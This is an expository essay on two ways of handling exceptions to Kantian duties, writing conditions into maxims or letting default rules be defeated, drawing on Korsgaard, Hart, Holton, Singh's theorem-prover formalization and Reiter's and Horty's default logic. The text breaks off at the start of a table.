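# Exceptions to Kantian Duties: Writing Them into Maxims or Letting General Rules Be Defeated

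## What are the two ways of handling an exception to a duty?

Kantian ethics is the moral tradition that began with Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who judged an act by the principle behind it rather than by its results. Readers associate him with strict duties, such as keeping promises and not lying. Each of these is a general duty, which means that it requires or forbids a broad type of act. Most people accept such duties but also think an emergency can justify breaking a promise, and few conclude from this that promises never bind anyone. An exception is a case that falls under a general duty but in which that duty, though it still stands, does not settle what to do.

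Philosophers and logicians have two main ways of handling exceptions to a principle such as "keep your promises". The specification approach adds conditions to the principle until it holds in every case it covers. The defeat approach leaves the principle unchanged and lets another rule override or cancel it in some cases. The difference matters for reading Kant and for programming a computer to reason from Kantian rules, since the programmer has to write the exceptions in one form or the other.

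### Maxims and the universal law test

Kant's test applies to maxims. A maxim is the principle an agent acts on, and Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), contrasts it with a law, which is valid for every rational being. A maxim is personal, and may reflect the agent's ignorance or inclinations. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, an attempt to program Kant's test into a theorem prover, follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in writing a maxim as a triple (C, A, G): "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". Kant's own example is a man who needs money, knows he cannot repay a loan, and thinks of promising repayment anyway. His maxim has these parts:

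- **C:** I am short of money.
- **A:** I borrow, and promise to repay although I know I will not.
- **G:** I get money quickly.

The universal law test checks whether the agent can will the maxim, without contradiction, as a law everyone acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* divides the test into four steps. First, the agent states the maxim. Second, the agent recasts it as a law of nature by which everyone in the same circumstances does the same act for the same purpose. Third, the agent checks whether the maxim is even conceivable in a world with that law. Fourth, if it is, the agent considers whether one could rationally will to act on it in that world. If the maxim fails the third step, the agent has a perfect duty, which allows no exception for the sake of inclination. If it fails the fourth, the agent has an imperfect duty, such as the duty to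 help others sometimes and to some extent.

Philosophers disagree about what the contradiction is. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, defends the practical contradiction reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve the agent's own goal once everyone used it for that goal. On her account, conduct of this kind works only because most people do not engage in it. In the loan example, the false promise gets the man his money only because the lender believes it, and lenders believe such promises only because borrowers usually mean them. If everyone short of money promised falsely, lenders would not believe them and the promise would stop producing loans. The man who wills his maxim together with its universal version therefore wills to get money by a promise and also wills a world in which such promises get no money.

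On the rival logical reading, the universalised act becomes inconceivable, and on the rival teleological reading, it conflicts with a natural purpose or with a harmony of human purposes. The practical reading also has gaps. Korsgaard concedes that killing for revenge is hard to rule out this way, because the killer gets what he wants even if everyone does the same. Singh nonetheless adopts the practical reading, as does Olson (2026) in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, a second attempt to put the test into formal logic.

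The verdict depends on what happens to the goal, so the maxim has to include a goal. Korsgaard discusses an example from the philosopher Paul Dietrichson, in which a woman resolves to kill any baby she bears that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard thinks this is not yet a properly formulated maxim, because it contains no reason for the killing. Her own example, which does include a reason, is killing children who cry more than average at night in order to get enough sleep. Circumstances also matter, because changing C produces a different maxim, which may get a different verdict. The specification approach depends on this.

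### What goes into the test and what comes out

Olson describes the test as taking in maxims and yielding moral norms. A maxim is one agent's principle, and the test determines whether acting on it is permissible or forbidden. If it is forbidden, the agent has a duty to refrain.

Such a verdict is narrower than a general duty. If the loan maxim fails, it follows only that people have a duty not to make false promises for money when they are short of it. "Keep your promises" also covers promises that people made in good faith and now find hard to keep. According to an editorial note in the translation of Kant's *Groundwork*, universalizability can disqualify specific maxims, but it cannot by itself yield a positive duty such as keeping promises. A Kantian who speaks of a general duty to keep promises has therefore either generalised from many verdicts or drawn on another of Kant's formulas,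 such as the requirement to treat humanity as an end in itself.

Someone who takes the specification approach changes the input to this process by rewriting the maxim to include the exceptional circumstance and then testing the new version. Someone who takes the defeat approach keeps the output, a general duty, and adds an account of when that duty gives way.

### Exceptions and counterexamples

Read as a universal generalisation, "All promises must be kept" has the logical form ∀x (Px → Kx), which means that for every x, if x is a promise, then one must keep x. A single promise that someone may justifiably break refutes it. Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, observes that a statement of this form can have counterexamples but not exceptions. Calling a case an exception means treating it as special, and so accepting the rule to which it is an exception.

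Holton traces the thought to a speech by Cicero. Opponents challenged the Roman citizenship of Lucius Cornelius Balbus, who came from Gades (now Cádiz). They cited Rome's treaties with several other peoples, which barred those peoples from becoming citizens. The treaty with Gades had no such clause. Cicero replied that the clauses were exceptions, so the general policy must have been to allow citizenship, and he won.

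*Know your exceptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2024), a study of how logics for artificial intelligence represent exceptions, sorts cases in which an instance does not fit a generalisation by whether the generalisation, the statement about the instance, or neither is wrong. If people are said to be able to reach a school only by bus or train, but Bob arrives by car, the generalisation is false and Bob is a counterexample. If every student has a unique card number, but the register gives Alice someone else's, the entry is an error. If students have no salary, but Eve, a doctoral student, has a bursary, both statements are correct and Eve is an exception.

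Broken promises divide in a similar way. A person who breaks a promise out of laziness has done wrong, and the duty still holds, much as the rule about card numbers holds despite a clerical mistake. A person who breaks one to save a life has done nothing wrong, so any fault lies with the generalisation. On the specification approach, the life-saving breach is a counterexample to the broad principle, so we replace that principle with a narrower one that the case does not refute. On the defeat approach, the duty was never a universal generalisation.

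Kant uses "exception" in another sense. In the *Groundwork*, the wrongdoer wants the opposite of his maxim to remain the law while he takes the liberty of an exception for himself, or just for this once. This describes cheating, but it need not describe a person who breaks a promise to help someone in danger, because that person can gladly allow everyone else to do the same.

### Monotonic and nonmonotonic reasoning

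Whether a rule can survive an exception depends on the logic in which one reasons with it. Ordinary deductive reasoning is monotonic: adding premises never removes a conclusion already drawn. In nonmonotonic reasoning, new information can remove one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes such conclusions as having real but tentative support from their premises. Sacco and colleagues have an example that fits in four lines, in which "Carnivora" is the zoological order that includes cats, dogs and bears:

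1. Carnivora eat meat.
2. Po belongs to the Carnivora.
3. So Po eats meat.
4. Po is a panda, and pandas live on plants.

If line 1 means that every member of the order Carnivora eats meat, then line 3 follows, and it still follows after we add line 4. The result is a contradiction, which we can resolve only by giving up one of the premises. If line 1 instead means that Carnivora normally eat meat, then line 3 follows from the first two lines but no longer follows once we add line 4, and lines 1 and 2 stay unchanged.

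One can also rewrite line 1 as "all Carnivora except pandas eat meat". This removes the contradiction and keeps the reasoning monotonic, but line 3 no longer follows from the first two lines, because one must first establish that Po is not a panda. Each exception added to the rule adds another fact to check before drawing any conclusion, which is a serious problem for a reasoner with little information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related point about courts in 1949, that a judge has to reach a decision on an incomplete set of facts, namely those that the two parties present.

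### One promise, written twice

The case that best shows the two approaches side by side also comes from Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. You promise to visit a friend the next day, but when it is time to leave, someone is dangerously ill, and going would mean neglecting them.

Hart was arguing against rule-sceptics, who held that talk of legal rules hides the fact that law is only what courts decide. Part of their evidence was that nobody can list a rule's exceptions in advance. Hart agreed that nobody can, but denied that this shows there are no rules. People accept the illness as an adequate reason to break the promise, yet a rule still requires them to keep promises. "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule," he wrote. Holton adds that the exception doesn't depend on vagueness. The promise may be as clear an example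 of a promise as one will ever find, so you can't avoid the problem by claiming that you never really made one.

On the specification approach, the case becomes a finer maxim:

- **C:** I have promised to visit a friend, and going would mean neglecting someone who is dangerously ill.
- **A:** I stay with the sick person.
- **G:** The sick person gets the care they need.

The maxim passes the test. If everyone in these circumstances did the same, the sick would get their care, so the maxim's goal would still be met. People could also still make promises to visit, since emergencies of this sort are rare and friends could rely on each other the rest of the time.

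If the maxim of staying passes the test, that shows only that you may stay. To show that you must, you have to test the opposing maxim of going anyway to keep your word. We can conceive of a world in which everyone leaves the dangerously ill to keep social appointments, so the contradiction has to come at the fourth step: an agent who may one day need help cannot rationally will such a world. But the fourth step yields only the imperfect duty to help sometimes and to some extent. Showing that you must stay with this person today takes further argument.

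The defeat approach represents the same case as two default rules and a priority ordering. A default rule is a rule whose conclusion you draw unless something in the case blocks it. A priority ordering ranks default rules to determine which prevails when they conflict.

- **Rule 1:** If you have promised to do something, do it.
- **Rule 2:** If someone is dangerously ill and would otherwise go without care, look after them.
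- **Priority:** Where you cannot follow both, Rule 2 prevails over Rule 1.

While you know only about the promise, you conclude from Rule 1 that you should go. When you learn of the illness, you conclude from Rule 2 that you should stay, and Rule 2's priority blocks the earlier conclusion. If the sick person's sister then arrives to take over, Rule 2 no longer applies, and you again conclude that you should go. Neither rule changes. The reasoning is nonmonotonic because new information can make you withdraw a conclusion. Default logic, which the computer scientist Ray Reiter published in 1980, is one way of making "unless something blocks it" exact.

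Both versions include the judgement that the illness matters more than the visit. In the finer maxim, this judgement depends on the added circumstance, and the universal law test is supposed to justify it. In the pair of rules, it depends on the priority of one rule over the other. The test does not obviously supply that priority, so someone has to justify it on other grounds.

### Three tests for comparing them

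Both versions lead to the sickbed, so Hart's case cannot by itself decide between them. Three tests can separate them.

Maxim individuation means deciding which description of an action is the maxim to be tested, and how detailed it should be. Your staying at home also fits the description "I break a promise whenever something else seems more important", and that maxim is harder to universalize than the more detailed one. If everyone made promises on those terms, few people would rely on promises, so an agent who wants others to rely on hers could no longer use them for that purpose. A maxim can also be too detailed. In Olson's example, a woman called Karli gets travel money from her friend Jan by making a false promise. The universal version of her maxim cannot be that everyone falsely promises Jan, at the same time and place. Some particulars have to be left out, but the test doesn't specify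 which. A defender of default rules avoids part of this difficulty but still has to choose which types of act the rules cover.

A gerrymandered maxim has irrelevant or overly narrow conditions that let it pass the universal law test. Singh gives the example of a man who resolves to lie for easy money when his name is John Doe. So few people share the name that universal adoption would hardly reduce anyone's trust, so the maxim passes when it should not. Singh accepts this as a limitation of the system and leaves separating relevant from irrelevant circumstances to future work. To prevent such gerrymandering, Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim and keeps only the act and the purpose. This blocks the John Doe maxim, but it also removes the part where the more specific maxim states Hart's exception. The defeat approach can also be abused, since an agent could invent a convenient rule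 or rank it too high.

**Manageability.** The number of conditions or rules one needs, and the work of keeping them correct, vary with the duty. Hart thought the exceptions to the rule against killing, such as self-defence, were few and simple enough to identify, but that a complete list was impossible for promises. Holton draws out the resulting dilemma: nobody can list every exception after "unless", and "keep your promises unless there is reason not to" is trivial. Sacco and colleagues warn that a list presented as complete is false if its compiler forgot even one exception. This is a practical problem for anyone who maintains a rule base, the stored set of rules from which a machine draws its verdicts. Programmers who use default rules don't need the full list, provided they can work out which existing rules each new rule should override.

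## How does writing an exception into a maxim work?

On the specification approach, you deal with an exception in three steps. You describe what you are about to do as a maxim, add the circumstance that seems to set this case apart, and run the universal law test on the new maxim. A well-known hard case for Kantians shows how this goes. A murderer called Bill knocks at your door and asks whether Sara, whom he intends to kill, is at home. She is, and you are thinking of telling him that she has gone out. The plainest description of this gives the following maxim:

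- **C:** Someone asks me where a person is.
- **A:** I give a false answer.
- **G:** The questioner believes me.

The maxim of lying in answer to such questions fails, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe the answers. You can narrow it by adding to the circumstances (C) that the questioner means to kill the person he is asking about and thinks you don't know it, while keeping the act (A) and the goal (G) the same. The narrower maxim passes. Even if everyone lied to such questioners, a murderer who thought nobody had recognised him would still expect the honest answer that any other caller would get, so he would believe the lie. Christine Korsgaard makes this argument in a 1986 essay on the right to lie.

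You choose the condition by judgement at the second step and apply the universal law test only at the third. The philosophers Henry Richardson and Alan Donagan tried to give that judgement a firmer basis.

### Richardson on narrowing a norm

Richardson proposed specification as a general method in "Specifying Norms" (1990). It spread through medical ethics after Tom Beauchamp and James Childress took it up in later editions of their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Before that, people who reasoned from principles mostly either deduced a verdict from one principle or weighed several against each other case by case. Richardson objected to the weighing because of "its arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding". Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out his definition and then criticises the method. One norm specifies another if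 it meets these conditions:

- **Narrowing:** Read both norms as absolute. Every act that satisfies the new one also satisfies the old one.
- **Substance:** The new norm adds a clause about what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom. Merely changing the logical form or creating an exception does not count.
- **Relevance:** The added clause bears on the norm it qualifies.

For example, "respect people's autonomy" becomes a norm telling doctors to follow the instructions that patients left while they were still competent.

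By this definition, "keep your promises unless someone is dangerously ill" does not specify "keep your promises". Someone who breaks a promise in order to nurse the sick satisfies the new norm but violates the old one, if the old one is read as absolute, so the new norm is looser rather than narrower. Richardson's method works better on norms whose content is already open. For example, "honour the trust of people to whom you make promises" could be specified as "visit when you said you would or, if an emergency prevents it, tell them at once". Doing either arguably honours the other person's trust. But this approach requires an argument for making the general duty about trust rather than promises.

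Richardson resolves a conflict between two norms by refining both. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that would help. One adds clauses to the norm of autonomy about whether the patient is competent, and clauses to the norm of beneficence about how large and how certain the benefit is. Richardson says that if the refined norms no longer conflict, simply inspecting them will often show what to do, but he accepts that some conflicts will remain.

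Furlan objects that one cannot decide which norm to narrow, or by how much, without already having decided which norm matters more in cases of this kind. That seems right, so specification does not replace weighing, but it does make the result explicit so that other people can check it against further cases. Furlan also argues that a specified norm cannot both stay true to the original and change its content. This is less convincing, because a specified norm can demand something more definite than the original while still permitting nothing that the original forbade, which is all that the narrowing condition requires.

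### Donagan on rules without exceptions

In *The Theory of Morality* (1977), Donagan defends what he calls the common morality of the Hebrew-Christian tradition. Its one basic principle, close to Kant's formula of humanity, is to respect every human being, oneself included, as a rational creature. Donagan holds that this principle and the rules that follow from it have no exceptions. So when a rule seems to forbid a permissible act, he has to show either that the rule, properly stated, does not forbid it or that the act is wrong after all. McConnell goes through Donagan's examples in *Moral Absolutism and the Problem of Hard Cases* (1981).

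In one of them, a fat man leading a group of cave explorers out gets stuck in the exit. The rising tide will drown everyone but him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. Donagan suggests that they may use it, even though this would kill an innocent man. People who set out on a dangerous venture could reasonably agree beforehand that, if it came to a choice, fewer of them should die, since each would improve his own chances by agreeing. Donagan thinks the agreement may count even if nobody voiced it. In a companion case, the explosion would kill two picnickers outside the cave, who had agreed to nothing, and Donagan expects many people who would accept the first killing to condemn this one. In effect, he has added a condition about consent to the rule against killing the innocent.

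He makes no such addition to the rule for two shipwrecked English seamen who, after eight days without food, killed a dying boy and ate him. He judges that they did wrong, but in circumstances so extreme that they bore little or no blame.

McConnell's main criticism concerns the consent condition. In a case from Bernard Williams, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives but offers to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, kills one. All twenty beg Jim to accept. Donagan says he must refuse, partly because Jim cannot know that the captain will keep his word. McConnell replies that the explorers in the cave also can't be sure that the dynamite will clear the exit or that the man won't work himself free. Donagan therefore accepts tacit consent as justifying the killing in the cave but rejects the captives' explicit consent as justifying Jim's. Anyone who writes a condition into a rule is committed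 to applying it wherever it holds, and Donagan does not seem willing to do that here.

### Singh's definitions

Writing the test as a computer program makes these choices explicit, because a programmer has to state every condition. Singh wrote the universal law test as an axiom in José Carmo and Andrew Jones's Dyadic Deontic Logic, a logic with an obligation operator, O{A|B}, which means that A is obligatory in context B. Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues had already implemented this logic in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs and can search for them. Singh's addition is about a hundred lines long.

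In the definitions below, M is the maxim (C, A, G), s is the agent, p is any person and w is a possible world (one way things might be). C and G are statements that are true or false at a world. A becomes one once we specify who is acting.

- **Willing:** will(M, s) ≡ ∀w (C → A(s)). At every world where the circumstances hold, s does the act.
- **Effectiveness:** effective(M, s) ≡ ∀w (will(M, s) ↔ G). The goal comes about if s wills the maxim, and only then.
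- **Not universalizable:** ∀w [(∀p will(M, p)) → ¬effective(M, s)]. If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective.
- **Well-formed:** ∀w [¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))]. Singh explains this as meaning that the circumstances do not already contain the goal or the act.
- **Universal law axiom:** If a maxim is well-formed and not universalizable, it is prohibited.

Singh added well-formedness after finding that the axiom is inconsistent without it. This condition is meant to exclude maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast", which cannot guide action.

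The definition of willing does not include the goal. So if two people say the same false thing in the same circumstances, one to deceive and the other to amuse, each wills the other's maxim as well as their own. The goal matters only to whether the maxim is effective.

Singh used Nitpick, a tool that searches for counterexamples, to check that the axiom does not already follow from the underlying logic and is consistent with it. Singh then ran eight tests drawn from the Kantian literature, such as whether obligations can contradict each other and whether the system can prohibit violence as well as false promises. The new system passed all eight, a 1976 formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the underlying logic alone passed none.

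### Lies, jokes and the murderer at the door

Singh's three example proofs concern lying, joking and Bill.

Singh defines a lie as a maxim whose act is knowingly saying something false and whose goal requires that someone believe it. The main factual assumption is a convention of trust, under which nobody believes a given falsehood if everyone utters it. If everyone wills the maxim, everyone utters the falsehood and nobody believes it. The goal therefore fails, and the axiom prohibits the maxim. The argument also makes the technical assumptions that the maxim is well-formed and that its circumstances hold at every world.

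**Joking.** Only the goal changes, and it no longer requires belief. People may stop believing the story, but it can still amuse them, so Singh concludes that joking is permissible. The specification lies in the goal (G) rather than the circumstances (C), since the act and circumstances could be identical to a liar's.

**The murderer.** This proof needs more assumptions. Singh assumes that you protect Sara only if Bill, the murderer, believes she is out, and that nobody believes a statement they take to be a lie. The assumption Singh calls the heaviest is that once a maxim is universal, people expect each other to act on it, so if Bill believes that you believe you are in circumstances C, he believes that you will do A. Bill thinks you take him for an ordinary caller, so he has no reason to expect the lie. Singh concludes that you may lie to him. The argument does not extend to a murderer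 who announces his intentions. Korsgaard concedes this and says that the right response to him is to refuse to answer.

The arguments are plausible, but the published Isabelle proofs do not follow them. The proof about lying cites neither the definition of a lie nor the convention of trust. Singh notes that the murderer proof does not use the common-sense assumptions because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. That proof cites only the premises that Bill's own maxim is well-formed and that he is at the door.

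The trouble comes from the formula for well-formedness. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. The formula therefore requires that C be true, and that A(s) and G be false, at every world. The rest follows:

1. At every world, C holds and s does not do A, so s does not will the maxim.
2. So it is never the case that everyone wills it.
3. So "if everyone wills it, it is not effective" is true whatever the maxim says, because its first part is never true.
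4. So the axiom prohibits the maxim.

So, taken literally, the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, including the one about joking. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the assumptions of the joking proof contradict the axiom. When Nitpick was used to check that the axiom does not follow from the underlying logic, it found a counterexample of exactly this form, with one person, one world, a true circumstance, and a false act and goal.

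The English explanation of well-formedness is sounder than the formula. Whether "I eat breakfast" already contains "I eat breakfast" depends on what the maxim means, but the formula makes it a claim about what happens at every world. Until someone fixes this, the proofs cannot show that a machine has distinguished lies from jokes. The other definitions can still be examined by hand, using the English explanation of well-formedness.

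### One act under two maxims

Take a maxim M = (C, A, G) and a finer one, M⁺ = (C and D, A, G), which adds a circumstance D. On Singh's definition, anyone who wills M also wills M⁺:

1. Suppose s wills M. Then s does A at every world where C holds.
2. Every world where both C and D hold is a world where C holds.
3. So s does A at every world where both hold, which is what willing M⁺ means.

One maxim can still fail the test while the other passes. Let M be the maxim of answering falsely whenever someone asks where a person is, and let D be the condition about the disguised murderer. M fails, but M⁺, which adds D to M, passes. A habitual liar who lies to Bill wills both, so his act falls under a prohibited maxim and a permitted one.

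Singh's verdicts apply to maxims, so this is not a contradiction. The liar has a duty to give up M and may keep M⁺, and he can do both by lying only to disguised murderers. The definitions don't settle which maxim he is acting on when he answers the door. Kantians usually say that it is the principle he understands himself to be following. Singh's definition of willing, by contrast, depends only on what a person does at each world, and the habitual liar and the protector of Sara do the same thing at Bill's door.

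The definitions also have a consequence that Singh does not draw. When everyone wills a maxim, s does too, so the maxim is effective only if its goal is achieved. Suppose M⁺ fails, meaning that its goal is not achieved when everyone wills it. By the derivation above, if everyone wills M, everyone also wills M⁺, so the goal the two maxims share is not achieved and M fails too. Adding a circumstance while keeping the act and goal fixed can therefore make a failing maxim pass, but cannot make a passing maxim fail. An agent can thus keep adding conditions without risk, which makes tailored maxims a threat and is why Olson keeps circumstances out of maxims altogether.

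### When new facts change the verdict

Adding a condition to a maxim is different from adding a fact to what the reasoner knows. Let B be the background facts. B prohibits a maxim if one can derive, from B and the supposition that everyone wills the maxim, that the maxim's goal fails. Otherwise, B permits it. Singh treats the lack of such a derivation as permission when explaining that the assumptions about Bill are too weak to produce a prohibition.

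Because ordinary deduction is monotonic, a prohibited maxim stays prohibited whatever facts are added to B. A maxim is permitted only as long as no prohibition can be derived, so a new fact may end the permission by supplying a missing step in the derivation. The table shows this for the broad maxim of answering falsely when someone asks where a person is.

| Facts entered | Can one derive that the goal fails? | Verdict |
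|---|---|---|
| None about trust | No | Permitted |
| If everyone utters a falsehood, nobody believes it | Yes | Prohibited |
| The same, and this questioner is a murderer | Yes | Prohibited |

Learning that the caller is a murderer doesn't make the broad maxim permissible. To get permission to lie, you have to test a narrower maxim, and that permission is provisional. Suppose you learn that Bill's picture has been on the news and that he knows you have seen it. He now believes you think you are talking to a murderer, so by Singh's strongest assumption he expects you to lie. He will not believe you, so the lie no longer protects Sara.

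Under the specification approach, therefore, prohibitions are monotonic but permissions are not. This is awkward for a machine in two ways. If the machine treats the lack of a prohibition as permission, then the fewer facts it has, the more it is permitted to do. And if someone enters a false fact that yields a prohibition, the prohibition stays until someone deletes that fact, however many true facts are added.

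Thomas Powers, who assessed the prospects for a Kantian machine in 2006, listed automating a nonmonotonic logic among the technical obstacles. Singh answers that Dyadic Deontic Logic allows obligations to be retracted as the context changes. It does this by making the context part of the statement, so an obligation in one context need not be an obligation in another. Isabelle's logic remains monotonic, so a proof of O{A|B} from certain premises still holds when more premises are added. A permission that rests on failing to find a derivation has to be tracked outside the logic.

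### Can anyone finish the list of exceptions?

Furlan argues that nobody can ever know that a maxim includes every relevant fact, which matters if a single overlooked fact can overturn a permission. He defends the uncodifiability thesis, which holds that no finite set of rules captures how moral properties depend on non-moral facts. He argues that any feature of a case may change the moral weight of any other, and that there may be infinitely many combinations of features.

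The infinite number of cases does not by itself establish this, since a single rule can settle infinitely many cases, as "a whole number is even if it is divisible by two" does. Furlan also needs the claim, which he takes from the philosopher John McDowell, that the cases share no pattern that can be stated without moral words. Kind acts, for example, may have no common feature by which someone who didn't understand kindness could identify them. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replies that such arguments show only limits in humans' ability to formulate rules. But those limits are enough to prevent a person who has to write the rules from finishing the list.

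Even Richardson does not expect anyone to finish writing exceptions into maxims. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, "Moral Reasoning" (2003), he calls it highly unlikely that any moral theory will let us deduce what to do in every concrete case, and he doubts that priority rules could cover all contingencies.

Millgram (2025), in *Electronic Conformism and Logical Elitism*, gives a more practical reason. People allow for exceptions because they know they overlook things and don't know what kinds of things they might be overlooking, so they cannot specify in advance what they need to check. His examples are online forms, whose programmers have to turn loose inferences into strict ones. A friend of his, flying home during the pandemic, had to declare that her vaccinations had been given either in the country of arrival or elsewhere, when the right answer was both. Each new condition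 has exceptions of its own. Adding a "both" option would mean deciding which countries' documents to accept, and then what to do about travellers whose documents are unusual.

A Kantian can reply that the universal law test does not need a stored list, because we can apply it to a new maxim for each new case, including cases that nobody foresaw. This answer is only partial, because whoever writes the new maxim still has to decide which features of the case to include and can leave one out.

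### Holton's "That's it" clause

Holton proposes adding a clause to a rule that refers to all the other moral rules without naming any of them. This is meant to complete the rule without listing every exception. He calls the clause "That's it", and it depends on a relation between arguments that he calls supersession.

Suppose one argument applies a moral rule to certain facts and reaches a verdict. A second argument supersedes it if two conditions hold:

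- The facts in the second argument entail those in the first, but not the other way round. The second says everything that the first says and something more.
- The two verdicts are incompatible.

"That's it" then means that no true moral rule and set of true statements supersede the ones in this argument. Holton adds the clause to the rule as a condition and to the argument as a premise:

1. This is a killing.
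2. For every x, if x is a killing and That's it, you may not do x.
3. That's it.
4. So you may not do this.

Now suppose the killing was in self-defence. A second argument adds the premise that this was done in self-defence, and its rule is that if x is a killing done in self-defence and That's it, you may do x. It supersedes the first argument because it includes everything in that argument, adds a fact and reaches the opposite verdict. A third argument could supersede the second by adding that the killing was not necessary for the defence. A fourth could add that the killer didn't realise this, and a fifth that he would have realised it with due care.

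If Hart is right that exceptions cannot be listed exhaustively, this series never ends. Holton answers by distinguishing valid arguments, whose conclusions follow from their premises, from sound ones, which are valid and have true premises. For any moral argument, one can construct a valid argument that would supersede it, but it does not follow that a sound one exists. If the killer was not defending himself and had no other excuse, the argument about self-defence has a false premise. Nothing then supersedes the original argument, so line 3 is true and the killing was wrong.

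The argument in lines 1 to 4 is deductively valid, and the reasoning is monotonic. When you learn that the killing was in self-defence, line 4 still follows from lines 1 to 3, but you withdraw it because line 3 has turned out to be false. If you kept line 3 and added the facts and the rule about self-defence, you would have a contradiction, as with the panda that belongs to the Carnivora. Unlike in the panda case, you know which premise to give up. It is always line 3, "That's it", so no exception changes the rule in line 2.

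All the uncertainty about exceptions is therefore now in line 3. To be certain of that line, you would have to know that no true moral rule, applied to any true facts about the case, would overturn the verdict. Holton accepts that such certainty is hard to reach, but says that a decision can be justified without it. His definitions are also circular, because the rules in the definition of supersession themselves contain "That's it", though he regards the circularity as harmless.

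Holton's clause suits a general rule better than it suits a maxim. The universal law test requires you to imagine everyone acting in circumstances C, and if C includes "and nothing else matters", you cannot do this without saying what might have mattered. A supporter of the specification approach could use the clause to state the duty that results from the test, but would still have to describe the circumstances in the maxim being tested. In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen agrees with Holton that exceptionless principles are hard to find, and argues that a principle can have exceptions and still explain why acts are right or wrong.

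Line 3 is a serious obstacle for someone building a reasoning machine. The philosopher and logician John Horty objected that, under a proposal much like Holton's, the possible exceptions would be open-ended and nobody could verify that none applied. Holton concedes this. He says that he is not offering a procedure for reaching decisions, and that rules of his kind serve to confirm a judgement already made and to justify it to others. Horty recommended default logic instead, which lets a reasoner draw the conclusion without first proving that there is no exception.

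## How does defeating a general duty work?

The British philosopher W. D. Ross brought the defeat approach into modern ethics fifty years before default logic. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argued that people have several basic duties, none of which always prevails. He listed fidelity (which covers promises and truthfulness), making amends, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others. He called these prima facie duties and contrasted them with a person's duty proper, which is what the person must actually do.

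On Ross's account, most acts have several morally relevant features. Staying with a sick friend may break a promise, which counts against it, and relieve suffering, which counts in its favour. Each feature creates a prima facie duty, but the duty proper depends on all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prima facie obligation as good but defeasible grounds for believing that one ought to fulfil it. Ross meant something stronger. He thought a prima facie duty was a real fact about the act, and he apologised for the Latin phrase because it suggests that the duty is only apparent. Even when the illness outweighs the promise, the promise still counts against staying.

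Ross thought an act can be right even when another would produce a better outcome. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, he thought you should keep it, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. He considered the duty to keep promises especially stringent, but he saw no general rules for ranking duties and left the final decision to judgement about the particular case. He took Kant to deny that a promise could ever give way to a duty to help, although Kant wrote of grounds of obligation that may be too weak to bind.

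### Reiter's default rules

Ross gave no procedure for getting from a set of duties to a verdict. Default logic supplies one, provided someone writes down the rules. Reiter's default rules have the form α : β / γ, with these parts:

- **Prerequisite (α):** what you must have established.
- **Justification (β):** what must be consistent with everything you accept.
- **Conclusion (γ):** what you may then conclude.

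In default logic, you can assume the justification without proving it, as long as you have no proof that it is false. This is how default logic avoids the problem with Holton's "That's it" clause.

Hart's promise case needs four statements. P means that you promised to visit, I that someone is dangerously ill and would otherwise go without care, V that you visit, and N that you stay and nurse the sick person. The two duties become these rules:

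- **Promise rule:** P : V / V. If you promised to visit, and nothing you accept rules out visiting, visit.
- **Care rule:** I : N / N. If someone is ill and without care, and nothing you accept rules out nursing them, nurse them.

What you may conclude from a set of facts W and a set of default rules D is called an extension. To check whether a set of statements E is one, you build a series of sets and compare the result with E:

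1. E₀ = W.
2. Eᵢ₊₁ = Th(Eᵢ) ∪ {γ : (α : β / γ) ∈ D, α ∈ Eᵢ and ¬β ∉ E}, where Th(Eᵢ) is everything that follows deductively from Eᵢ.
3. E is an extension if it equals the union of all the Eᵢ.

A default rule's conclusion must be consistent with both the facts and what the other default rules produce. The second line therefore compares each justification with the finished set E, so you have to guess E before you can check it.

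If you know only about the promise, W = {P}. The promise rule applies, and the single extension contains V, so you should go. When you learn about the illness, W becomes {P, I, ¬(V ∧ N)}, where the last item means you can't do both. Now there are two extensions, and the logic doesn't rank them. One contains V, which rules out N and so blocks the care rule, while the other contains N, which rules out V and so blocks the promise rule.

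One way to get a single answer is to change the promise rule to P : V ∧ ¬I / V. Once the facts include I, they contradict the new justification, so only the extension with N remains. Unlike an ordinary rule with an exception written in, this rule doesn't require you to prove that nobody is ill before setting out. But the programmer still has to name the exception and edit the promise rule. The new rule also lacks the simple form α : β / β. Reiter proved that if every rule has that form, there is always at least one extension. With more complicated justifications, there may be none, which would leave a machine without an answer.

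### Horty's priorities

Horty keeps the rules unchanged and adds a priority ordering. In his 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*, he treats a reason as the premise of a default rule and writes the rule as premise → conclusion. The promise rule is P → V, the care rule is I → N, and promise < care means the care rule has higher priority.

Horty calls a set of default rules that an agent might rely on a scenario. Given a scenario S and the facts W, he classifies each available rule δ, including those outside S:

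- **Triggered:** W and the conclusions of the rules in S together entail δ's premise.
- **Conflicted:** W and the conclusions of the rules in S together entail the negation of δ's conclusion.
- **Defeated:** Some triggered rule has higher priority than δ, and its conclusion, together with W, entails the negation of δ's conclusion.

A rule is binding if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated. The agent should adopt a scenario that contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. (Horty adds a condition that stops rules from supporting each other in a circle, but it makes no difference here.) In every scenario, the facts in Hart's case trigger both rules, and the care rule defeats the promise rule. The remaining results are as follows.

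| Scenario | Conflicted rules | Binding rules | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
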